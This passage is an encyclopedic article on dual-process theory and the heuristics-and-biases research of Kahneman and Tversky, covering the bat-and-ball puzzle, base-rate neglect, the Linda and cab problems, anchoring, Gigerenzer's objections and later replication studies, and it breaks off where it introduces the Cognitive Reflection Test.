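# Dual-process theory of judgement: expert error, forecasting and human oversight of AI

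## Two kinds of thinking: the theory and its origins

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories which hold that people think in two ways. One is fast and effortless, and people use it to recognise a word or hear anger in a voice. The other is slow and takes attention, as when someone fills in a tax form or checks a long argument. Psychologists have proposed many versions and still argue about how sharp the division is. The best-known version is that of Daniel Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. He called the fast way System 1 and the slow way System 2.

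The distinction matters for experts and forecasters because much of their work starts from a quick impression, and the quality of that work depends on how good the impression is and whether they check it. A person who supervises an AI system similarly has to choose whether to accept its answer or make the effort to check it.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

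Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. That is wrong, because the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20 instead of $1.10. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00. Then 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10, so *b* is 0.05, or 5 cents.

The psychologist Shane Frederick used this puzzle to study how closely people monitor their first thoughts. Kahneman reported Frederick's results in his Nobel lecture, published as *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002): 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong. Presumably nearly all of them could have done the algebra. Kahneman thought the wrong answer was tempting because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and ten cents is a believable price for a ball.

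Kahneman also concluded that these students had answered without checking. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the counts, which show how many people gave the wrong answer but not whether some of them felt that something was off. Later experimenters studied that question.

### What the two systems are

System 1, or intuition, is fast, effortless thinking that produces an answer without deliberate control. System 2, or deliberation, is slow, effortful thinking that draws on limited attention and on working memory, the small mental store for holding and reworking information for a few seconds at a time.

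In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 bestseller that made the terms famous, Kahneman asked readers to look at the problem 17 × 24. Without working anything out, they know that it is a multiplication, that 123 is too small and that 12,609 is too big. These judgements come from System 1. But to get the exact answer, 408, most people have to find 17 × 20, keep the 340 in mind while they find 17 × 4, and then add the 68. Their muscles tense, their heart rate goes up and their pupils widen until they finish or give up.

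Kahneman assigned varied tasks to System 2, including counting the letter *a* on a page, comparing two washing machines and keeping up an unnaturally fast walk. All of them require attention, and people do them badly when their attention goes elsewhere. For example, a driver turning left into heavy traffic should not try to calculate 17 × 24.

Practice can move a task from System 2 to System 1. A beginner has to search slowly for a strong chess move, while a master often sees one immediately. Parking in a tight space takes concentration from most drivers but not from a garage attendant. The same problem may therefore call for System 2 in one person and System 1 in another, so the difficulty of the subject can't be what separates the two systems.

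In *Of 2 Minds*, an extract from the book's first chapter, Kahneman called the two systems "fictitious characters" and denied that either has a home in any one part of the brain. Colleagues disliked sentences such as "System 2 calculates products" because they seem to explain what a person does by putting a smaller person inside the head. Kahneman accepted that the sentence explains nothing. He used it as shorthand for the observations that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, interferes with driving and is accompanied by dilated pupils. He justified the shorthand by arguing that readers follow a story about agents more easily than a list of properties.

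### A stricter definition

Shorthand is fine for a popular book, but it gives researchers little to test. By 2013 the literature was full of long lists of paired adjectives, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious, and critics could point out that the features on a list do not always occur together. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two psychologists who had each spent decades on theories of this kind, accepted this point in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) and tried to say exactly what separates the two kinds of thinking. They kept a very short list of defining features and treated the rest as features that usually accompany them.

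| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs autonomously; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; lets a person simulate what is not the case |
| Common but not essential | Fast, parallel, unconscious, associative, prone to bias | Slow, one step at a time, conscious, rule-based, more often correct |

"Autonomously" means that the process starts whenever its trigger appears and runs without guidance. A visual illusion illustrates this. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has fins pointing inwards and the other has fins pointing outwards, and they still look unequal after you measure them.

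The second defining feature of System 2 is what Stanovich called cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs. Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes a little decoupling. The person has to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, work out that the total would be $1.20, and then reject the supposition.

Under this definition, speed doesn't distinguish the two systems, because a person can reason through working memory quickly and carelessly and still be using System 2. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them either, because intuition is often right and deliberation can lead to errors. Evans and Stanovich thought the most persistent mistake about these theories might be the belief that intuition causes all bad thinking and that deliberation reliably produces the correct answer.

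The definition also makes System 2 more unified than System 1. System 2 always involves the same working memory, while System 1 is everything else: some emotional reactions, some abilities that may be inborn, and any skill that a person has practised until it runs by itself. Stanovich came to prefer the name "the autonomous set of systems". The master's chess move and the mistaken answer that the ball costs 10 cents both come from System 1, so knowing that a judgement came from System 1 isn't enough to decide whether to trust it.

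Both authors stopped using the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because "System 1" sounds like the name of a single thing. They returned to the terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, though hardly anyone outside the field did the same.

### Where the theory came from

The idea that people have two ways of thinking is ancient, and many writers reached it independently. In the study of reasoning, the modern version began in 1975 with Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans's work on a card puzzle that Wason had devised.

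Four cards on a table show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one needs to turn over to test this rule: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. Only about one person in ten gets this right. Most pick the A alone or the A and the 3, which are the cards the rule mentions.

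Wason and Evans were struck that people who seemed to have just matched the cards to the words of the rule defended their choices by appealing to the logic of the task. This suggested that one process picked the cards and another supplied reasons afterwards. In a follow-up the next year, Evans and Wason told different groups that different solutions were correct and asked them to explain why. People justified whichever solution they were given, and were generally confident in their reasons.

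In this first version of the theory, the slow process justified the fast process's responses after the fact and did little to correct them. Later versions described deliberation more favourably.

In 1996 Steven Sloman distinguished associative thinking, which works by similarity and past experience, from rule-based thinking. By then psychologists who studied learning and social behaviour had similar theories, each with its own names for the two kinds of thinking. Stanovich gathered about a dozen of these theories into one table in 1999, and used the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 so as not to favour any of them. He and Richard West used the labels again in a 2000 paper, which Kahneman credited. By 2004 Stanovich's table had grown to 23 theories.

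The tables did some harm as well as good. Evans (2008), reviewing the field, found it remarkable how consistently different theorists described the two systems. Five years later, Evans and Stanovich blamed such efforts to group the theories, including their own, for the idea that there was one standard theory in which all the attributes had to occur together.

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) adopted the labels and combined them with an account of quick judgements in which people answer a hard question by answering an easier one. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought that combination to general readers in 2011. Evans and Stanovich wrote their 2013 paper partly as a defence that other researchers could cite. It was the second-most-cited paper that Sage, a large academic publisher, published in its journals in 2013, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance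 Debate on Dual Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024).

### One after the other, or both at once

People who accept two kinds of thinking still disagree about when each operates. In *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, Evans sorted the theories into two broad groups.

In the first camp, System 1 produces an answer and System 2 may or may not intervene. Evans named this arrangement default-interventionist, because the intuitive answer is the default. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, 10 cents comes to mind and the person either accepts it or checks it. To correct it, the person has to override (reject) the first answer and then work out a better one. Someone who distrusts 10 cents but cannot set up the sum manages only the first step.

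The second camp, which includes Sloman, holds that both kinds of thinking start together and run in parallel. The calculation is already under way when 10 cents comes to mind, and if the two results disagree, the person has to resolve the conflict. For a moment, they might half believe both answers. Sloman treated such simultaneous, contradictory beliefs as the sign of two systems, but Evans and Stanovich thought there could be two kinds of processing without them.

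Both designs have a difficulty. If deliberation begins only after an intuitive answer, something has to detect a sign of trouble and start it before any deliberate checking has taken place. If intuition and deliberation both always run, people put effort into every trivial question. That is hard to reconcile with their general reluctance to exert effort, which Kahneman thought was close to a law.

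Kahneman's account has elements of both. Both systems are active whenever a person is awake, but System 2 usually runs at low effort, and intuitive answers pass with little or no change. Evans and Stanovich classed this as default-interventionist, which seems fair because the intuition still comes first and stands unless something disturbs it.

### The older research on error

The work that made Kahneman's name began in 1969, decades before the two systems he is famous for got their labels. That year he invited Amos Tversky, a colleague at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, to speak to a seminar, and they argued about whether people have a good natural feel for statistics. To find out, they wrote a survey about realistic research problems. Tversky gave it to experts at a meeting of mathematical psychologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks. The experts greatly overestimated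 the chance that a result would hold up in a repeat of the experiment with a small sample. They also gave an imaginary graduate student very poor advice about how many observations to collect.

In 1974, five years into their collaboration, Kahneman and Tversky published a review in *Science* that described some 20 biases. Kahneman said in his Nobel lecture that they had held a two-system view from the start, before the terminology existed. That may be true, but their findings don't depend on the two-system view. For example, researchers can show that statisticians expect too much of small samples by comparing their answers with the mathematically correct ones, whether or not the mind has two systems.

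Much of the vocabulary for talking about error also comes from this older research. In one of its questions, a neighbour describes a man called Steve as shy, tidy and fond of detail, and people must judge whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Most people think of a librarian, because they judge how probable each job is by how much Steve resembles someone who does it. They are using a **heuristic**, a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one.

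They leave out the **base rate**, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant group before one knows anything about the individual case. Kahneman put the figure at more than 20 male farmers in the United States for every male librarian. Suppose, hypothetically, that the description fits half of all male librarians and only a tenth of male farmers. Then among 10 librarians and 200 farmers, it will fit 5 librarians and 20 farmers, so the odds are four to one that Steve is a farmer, even though the description is evidence that he is a librarian.

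**Bias** is error that leans in one direction on average. The *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* explains that the word once described the path of a bowling ball with lead in one side. Such a ball curves the same way on every throw. **Noise** is unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case, whether they come from different people or from one person on different days. Suppose three valuers assess a house worth $300,000. If all three put it at $330,000, their judgements are biased but not noisy. If they put it at $270,000, $300,000 and $330,000, their average is correct, but the seller's price depends on which valuer does the job. The research on heuristics dealt mainly with bias, since a shortcut that most people share pushes their answers the same way.

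## How quick judgements are made, and when they go wrong

When people decide that Steve is probably a librarian, they judge how much he resembles a librarian and report that as a probability. In 2002 Kahneman and Frederick named this **attribute substitution**, which means judging one quality of a thing by another that comes to mind more easily. They thought it could explain most of the shortcuts that Kahneman and Tversky described in the 1970s.

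### Answering an easier question

A doctor judging how likely it is that a patient has a rare disease can't see the probability directly, but notices without trying how much the patient looks like a typical case. People form such impressions all the time, whether or not they need them. They notice how similar two things are, whether one event could have caused another, and how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called these impressions natural assessments.

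Next, the doctor turns the impression into an answer to the original question, so a strong resemblance becomes a high probability. Finally, the doctor either accepts the answer or questions it. Kahneman thought that every explicit judgement has at least the passive approval of System 2, but this approval usually comes so easily that the doctor may never notice having answered a different question.

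Judging by resemblance often gives the right answer, because patients who look like typical cases of a disease are more likely to have it. It goes wrong when something changes the probability but not the resemblance. If the disease became ten times rarer, a patient would look just as typical of it but be less likely to have it. Researchers can test for this error by varying something that should change people's answers but can't change their impression, and checking whether the answers change.

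### Representativeness

Kahneman and Tversky used "representativeness" to mean how well a case matches a stereotype or other mental model. People who rely on it, as most do with Steve, neglect both the base rate and the quality of the evidence.

Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested this with a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who was intelligent but uncreative, liked order, and had little feeling for other people. Sixty-nine people ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each. Another 65 estimated each field's share of all graduate students. A third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

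The psychology students' likelihood rankings were almost the same as the resemblance rankings. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, was 0.97. The correlation between likelihood and the estimated size of the fields was −0.65, so the students tended to rank smaller fields as more likely. Over 95% thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although the estimated shares of those fields were 7% and 20% respectively.

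These students didn't trust the sketch. It supposedly came from projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets someone's responses to ambiguous material, and the students guessed that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time. Someone with so little faith in the evidence should stay close to the base rates. Kahneman and Tversky then told them that Tom was training to teach disabled children and asked them to explain his choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be wrong.

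In a second experiment, the researchers stated the base rates. They told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another 86 that the set described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds before the evidence by a number that represents the strength of the evidence. Both groups read the same sketches, so only their starting odds differed, at 30 to 70 in one group and 70 to 30 in the other. The second group's final odds should therefore have been (7/3)², or about 5.4, times as high. If the first group said 50% for a sketch, the second should have said about 84%. The actual averages across the sketches were 50% and 55%.

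One sketch, of a well-liked and able man called Dick, contained nothing that pointed to either profession. Both groups put him at 50%. Without a sketch, they gave the correct 30% and 70%, so they understood base rates but stopped using them when given an uninformative description.

Judging by resemblance also leaves out sample size. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which had more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 undergraduates, 53 said about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The correct answer is the small hospital, because small samples stray further from 50%. By chance alone, the small hospital would have about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25.

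### Linda

Linda is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction rule: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). But Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better even though it lowers the probability.

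Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice this once they saw the two statements side by side. Most didn't, so the researchers tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations".

| What people had to do | Who | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
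| Rate them, with the first reworded as "a bank teller whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Pick the statement on which to bet for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate them from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

They also showed 58 students an argument for each answer. One was that some bank tellers are not feminists, and Linda could be one of them. The other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Nearly two-thirds found the argument from resemblance more convincing, so prompting people to think about reasons did not eliminate the error.

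Knowing the subject didn't prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case histories, including one of a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Such a clot typically causes shortness of breath but not partial paralysis. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. They had understood the task, since 60 of the 62 whom the researchers asked said that listing one symptom did not rule out others. In a separate session, the researchers showed 24 doctors their own errors, and most were surprised and dismayed.

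Forecasters are at particular risk because they often work with scenarios. At a forecasting congress in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. A cause makes a story easier to believe, but adding details to a forecast cannot make it more probable, because each detail must also come true.

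### The cab problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness in similar conditions and finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

Most people say about 80%. To see why that is too high, imagine the witness looking at 100 of the city's cabs:

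- 15 are Blue, and the witness correctly calls 12 of them Blue (80% of 15).
- 85 are Green, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of them Blue (20% of 85).

The witness says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 times. So

P(Blue, given that the witness says Blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 0.41.

The witness's report raises the chance that the cab is Blue from 15% to 41%, so the cab is still more likely to be Green. People who answer 80% give the chance that the witness would say "Blue" if the cab were Blue, but the court needs the chance that the cab is Blue given that report. The same mistake leads people to overrate a positive result from a fairly accurate test for a rare disease.

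Kahneman and Tversky (1996) pointed out in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that people give a base rate more weight when they can read it as a cause. In another version of the cab problem, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs cause 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is identical, but people take the 85% into account because it suggests that Green drivers are reckless. A bare count of cabs seems to them to have nothing to do with this particular accident.

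### Predictions that are too extreme

When people predict an amount, the same substitution gives them a number that is too far from the average. Suppose a job candidate's interview score is 2 standard deviations above average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average.) Such a score beats about 98% of candidates. Suppose also that interview scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance at work. If both are in standard deviations from the average, the best prediction is

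predicted performance = correlation × score = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

On a performance scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the candidate's predicted score is 56, which is higher than about 73% of colleagues' scores. The intuitive prediction is 70, because an outstanding interview seems to imply an outstanding career.

The prediction has to move back towards the average because some causes of the high score, such as a lucky set of questions, won't help the candidate at work. If the correlation between interview scores and performance were 0, the best prediction would be 50 for everybody, and it would be 70 for this candidate only if the correlation were perfect.

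Tversky and Kahneman reported a study of whether people make this correction. Participants read descriptions of student teachers each giving a single practice lesson. Some rated the quality of the lesson on a percentile scale, and others predicted, on the same kind of scale, how good the teacher would be five years later. The two sets of numbers were the same, so people made no correction, though they presumably knew that one lesson reveals little about a teacher's distant future.

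After an extreme result, the next one tends to be closer to the average, a pattern statisticians call regression toward the mean. People who don't expect it may invent a cause for it. Flight instructors who had watched hundreds of landings reported that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. They wrongly concluded that praise hurts and criticism helps. A trainee who has just made an unusually good landing will probably do worse next time whatever the instructor says, and one who has just made a terrible landing will probably do better.

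### Availability

People can judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. This usually works because common things are easier to recall. But fame, vividness and recency also make things easier to recall, so they can make things seem more common or likely than they are. For example, seeing an overturned car by the road makes accidents seem more likely for a while.

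In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, 52 people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in *-ing* were in four pages of a novel, and another 53 estimated how many seven-letter words had *n* as the sixth letter. The median estimate was 13.4 for the first group and 4.7 for the second. Yet every seven-letter word ending in *-ing* has *n* as its sixth letter, so the second kind must be at least as common. When other students had a minute to write down such words, they averaged 6.4 for the *-ing* pattern and 2.9 for the other. The ending makes words easier to recall, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the words are common.

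People sometimes also see connections that are not there. Tversky and Kahneman described experiments in which Chapman and Chapman showed people without clinical training the diagnoses of imaginary mental patients, each with a drawing the patient had supposedly made. Participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. They had "rediscovered" unfounded clinical lore in data that did not support it. They kept this impression even when suspicious patients had drawn such eyes less often than others. Since suspicion makes people think of eyes, the pairing came to mind easily. A clinician who looks back over many cases could become more and more sure of a false rule in the same way.

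### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that a person considers before making an estimate. It pulls the estimate towards itself, even when it is obviously irrelevant. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

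People can also anchor on a number they work out themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but not nearly enough, since the correct answer is 40,320.

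In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman developed a standard way to measure anchoring. They first asked a calibration group to estimate a set of quantities without any anchors. They then gave other people the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as low and high anchors. For the length of the Mississippi, these were 70 and 2,000 miles. Because the calibration group shows what people estimate without an anchor, researchers can measure how far each anchor moves an estimate and compare the effect across questions about different quantities.

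*Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives an example of how to calculate an anchoring index. Some visitors to a science museum were asked whether the tallest redwood was more or less than 1,200 feet high, and others were asked the same question about 180 feet. The two groups' average estimates of its height were 844 and 282 feet. The anchors were 1,020 feet apart and the estimates 562 feet apart, so the index is 562/1,020, or 55%. It would be 0% if people ignored the anchors and 100% if they repeated them as their estimates.

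Anchoring doesn't fit attribute substitution, as Kahneman and Frederick recognised. People who estimate the height of a redwood are thinking about its height throughout, not substituting some other quality. There are two main explanations of the error. In the original one, people start at the anchor and adjust deliberately but stop too soon, which makes anchoring a failure of System 2. In the other, considering whether a tree might be 1,200 feet high brings to mind facts and images of very tall trees, which then shape the estimate. This makes anchoring mostly a product of System 1. Both processes probably occur. A student multiplying in a hurry does seem to be adjusting, but hardly anyone would choose a number on a wheel as a starting point.

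Anchoring may also distort judgements of risk. People would generally rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, than on drawing a red marble once from a bag that is half red. But the chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the single draw is the better bet. People seem to start at 90% and adjust too little. They make the reverse error with complex systems, underestimating the chance that at least one part will fail because they start from the small chance that a given part fails.

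### Gigerenzer's objections

In 1967 a review of more than 160 experiments concluded that people were reasonably good intuitive statisticians. Seven years later, Tversky and Kahneman's article in *Science* was much more critical of human judgement. Lejarraga and Hertwig linked this shift in psychologists' views to a change in method. The earlier experiments often let people learn probabilities from many examples, while the later ones mostly gave them a short written problem.

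The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer became the best-known critic of Kahneman and Tversky's account. Gigerenzer (1991) disputed both the claim that people were making errors and the claim that heuristics explained those errors. He restated his case in a direct exchange with Kahneman and Tversky in 1996.

The form of the question affects how often people make these errors. Doctors and jurors find the cab problem hard in percentages, but much easier when it is given as counts, with 12 correct and 17 mistaken reports of "Blue". The counts already contain the base rate, so people have fewer steps to do. Gigerenzer (1996) reported in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that using counts roughly tripled the share of people who reasoned in line with Bayes' rule, to about half. In the Linda problem, asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers,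 cut the share of people who made the error from about 85% to 20% or less.

Gigerenzer also disputed the standards for a correct answer. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, so on their view it doesn't apply to whether one person, Linda, is a bank teller. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean "plausible", and the word "and" has several uses. In some studies, between 20% and 50% of people seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. If so, they could rank "bank teller and feminist" as more probable without breaking a rule of probability.

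The point about language is stronger than the one about single events. People who call an outcome "probable" may well mean that it makes a good story. But the wording can't explain why over half of the students in the betting version chose the feminist bank teller, since the instructions didn't mention probability and the other bet would have paid off whenever theirs did. On single events, Kahneman and Tversky replied that any given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that almost everybody regards this as true rather than meaningless.

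The cab problem is a better example of a disputed standard. Gigerenzer complained that Tversky and Kahneman had assumed a single correct answer without asking how witnesses behave. The answer of 41% depends on the witness having the same error rates on the street as in the court's test. A witness who knows that most cabs are Green might say "Blue" only when very sure. If 150 of 1,000 cabs are Blue, and this witness calls 64 of the Blue cabs and 26 of the Green ones "Blue", then a report of "Blue" is correct 64 times out of 90, or 71% of the time. A standard model of perception gives these figures for a witness who can tell the colours apart as well as the one in the original problem and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. People who answer 80% probably haven't reasoned this way, but anyone who calls them wrong needs to state the assumption that the error rates stay the same.

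Gigerenzer's third complaint was that words such as "representativeness" are labels, with no detailed account of the mental process behind them. If people ignore a base rate, a researcher can blame representativeness, and if they rely on it too much, the researcher can blame anchoring. Because the theory can explain either result, it predicts neither. Collins considered this Gigerenzer's strongest argument in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a later commentary that was otherwise fairly critical of him. The problem is serious, though less so for the Tom W. experiment, where the researchers measured resemblance separately and used it to predict probability judgements.

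Gigerenzer wanted to replace the labels with exact rules. He and Daniel Goldstein proposed one called take-the-best. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is the national capital. If that clue favours one city, they choose it and ignore all other clues. Otherwise, they go to the next most reliable clue.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 real sets of data. Regression was slightly more accurate on the cases used to set its weights, with 77% correct against 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was more accurate, with 71% against 68%. Regression had partly fitted chance patterns in the first cases that did not recur in the new ones. Ignoring information can therefore improve a judgement when data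 are scarce and the future is uncertain. The answer of 80% in the cab problem is still wrong, but these results show that using a shortcut isn't a mistake in itself.

### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky protested that they themselves had discovered that people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages. In their 1983 paper, they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the 147 students, 65% gave the second group the larger figure, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When the students were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this mistake. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counts help people picture one group inside another.

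If that is right, counts should help only people who see both groups. Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking Stanford students about 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Of the 36 students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Among students who estimated only one of the two numbers, the median answer was in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers and over 50 for feminist bank tellers. Counting helped people catch the contradiction when they estimated both numbers, but it did not change their first impression.

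Gigerenzer answered that no one contradicts themselves if different people answer the two questions. That is true, but it is a weak objection. As Kahneman and Tversky remarked, a trial can show that one drug works better than another even if no patient takes both. People also rarely see both versions together in daily life. An analyst who reads a detailed scenario, for example, doesn't usually have a vaguer one to compare it with.

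Kahneman and Tversky softened their position on base rates. In 1996 they wrote that people give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them. They denied that experience or random sampling corrects this. In an experiment by Gluck and Bower, people diagnosed 250 patients from their symptoms and learned after each one whether they had been right. Three-quarters of the patients had a common disease and the rest had a rare one. Afterwards, people estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease, and they answered as if the two diseases had been equally common.

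Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the many experiments on whether people solve Bayes' rule problems better with counts than with probabilities. About 4% of people solved the problems when they were stated in probabilities, and about 24% did when they were stated in counts. Counts helped a lot, but most people still got the answer wrong, and 24% is well below the 50% that Gigerenzer had reported.

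Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, one of Gigerenzer's collaborators, ran experiments together on the Linda problem, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published the results in 2001. They tested, among other things, whether people misread "bank tellers and active feminists" as two separate groups to add together. Cheng, Fong and colleagues later repeated that work with 1,032 people and announced their analysis plan in advance. They compared this phrase with one that used "and are", which is harder to misread. The Linda error appeared again, consistent with the 1983 explanation.

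### Which findings have held up

From about 2011, psychologists began repeating well-known experiments with much larger samples. Many famous results did not replicate, but the main findings on heuristics replicated well.

Anchoring is one of the most reliably replicated effects in psychology. The review chapter *Anchoring effect* recommends it for classroom demonstrations because 20 participants are enough to show it reliably. In 2014 the Many Labs collaboration repeated tests of 13 effects with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The tests included four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and all four produced larger effects than in the original study.

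Many Labs also confirmed a framing effect, a change in people's choices when only the wording changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a gamble that might save everyone, but they prefer the gamble when the same certain option is described as 400 people dying. The effect in Many Labs was clear but only about half as large as in the original study. Other researchers repeated nine problems from a 1972 paper by Kahneman and Tversky on representativeness, including some on sample size, and replicated the original results for eight of them.

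The most useful recent check is by Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*. They ran 11 classic experiments on 2,058 American adults, showing different people different versions of a question, and repeated them on the same people a few weeks later. Ten of the 11 effects, including anchoring, framing and the Linda error, appeared both times. The exception was base-rate neglect, since people's answers to the engineer and lawyer problem did change with the base rate.

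That exception rules out the strong claim of the 1974 article, that people essentially ignore base rates once they have a description. The milder claim of 1996 can stand, because the result doesn't show that people give base rates as much weight as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers were testing the claim that the base rate makes no difference at all, and with over 2,000 people even a modest effect will show up. Kahneman and Tversky's own data from 1972 had already shown a small difference, of 50% against 55%.

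Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer as each participant, guided by that person's other answers. Asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the simulated participants correctly answered 54, and the anchor had no effect on them. Anchors have little influence when someone already knows the answer. The human participants, most of whom presumably didn't know the number, did follow the anchor.

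Social priming has a much worse record. This is the idea that a slight reminder of something can change a person's behaviour without their noticing. In a famous 1996 experiment, students who had rearranged sentences containing words linked to old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", walked more slowly down a corridor. Kahneman devoted much of a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to such studies and told readers that "disbelief is not an option".

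Soon afterwards, it became reasonable to doubt social priming. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with 120 people and automatic timing, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, people slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. Two of the effects that failed in Many Labs were also social priming. A glimpse of money did not make people more supportive of the existing social system, and a glimpse of the American flag did not make them more conservative. The priming of words is a separate matter, and the finding that people recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor" is secure.

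The failed replications of priming studies do more damage to Kahneman's book than to the research on heuristics. People can judge probability by resemblance even if reading the word "Florida" doesn't make them walk more slowly. But the failures weaken his account of System 1 as steering behaviour through cues people never notice.

Kahneman warned priming researchers in 2012 that he saw "a train wreck looming" and urged them to repeat one another's work. In 2017 Ulrich Schimmack and colleagues published a blog post on how weak the studies in the chapter were. Kahneman replied in the comments that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to give a reliable answer. He still believed that priming could affect behaviour, but accepted that the evidence was weaker than he had thought when he wrote the chapter. He also acknowledged the irony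 that his first paper with Tversky was about researchers who trust small samples too much.

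## What sets off deliberation and what it achieves

Shortcuts account for many wrong first answers, but not for why people keep those answers when they could work out the right ones. The classic explanation is that System 2 could catch the mistake, but people avoid the effort of checking. Experiments since 2005 have supported part of it and contradicted the rest.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

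Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, turned the bat-and-ball puzzle into a short test by adding two more questions. One is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The other is when a patch of lily pads covers half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 48.

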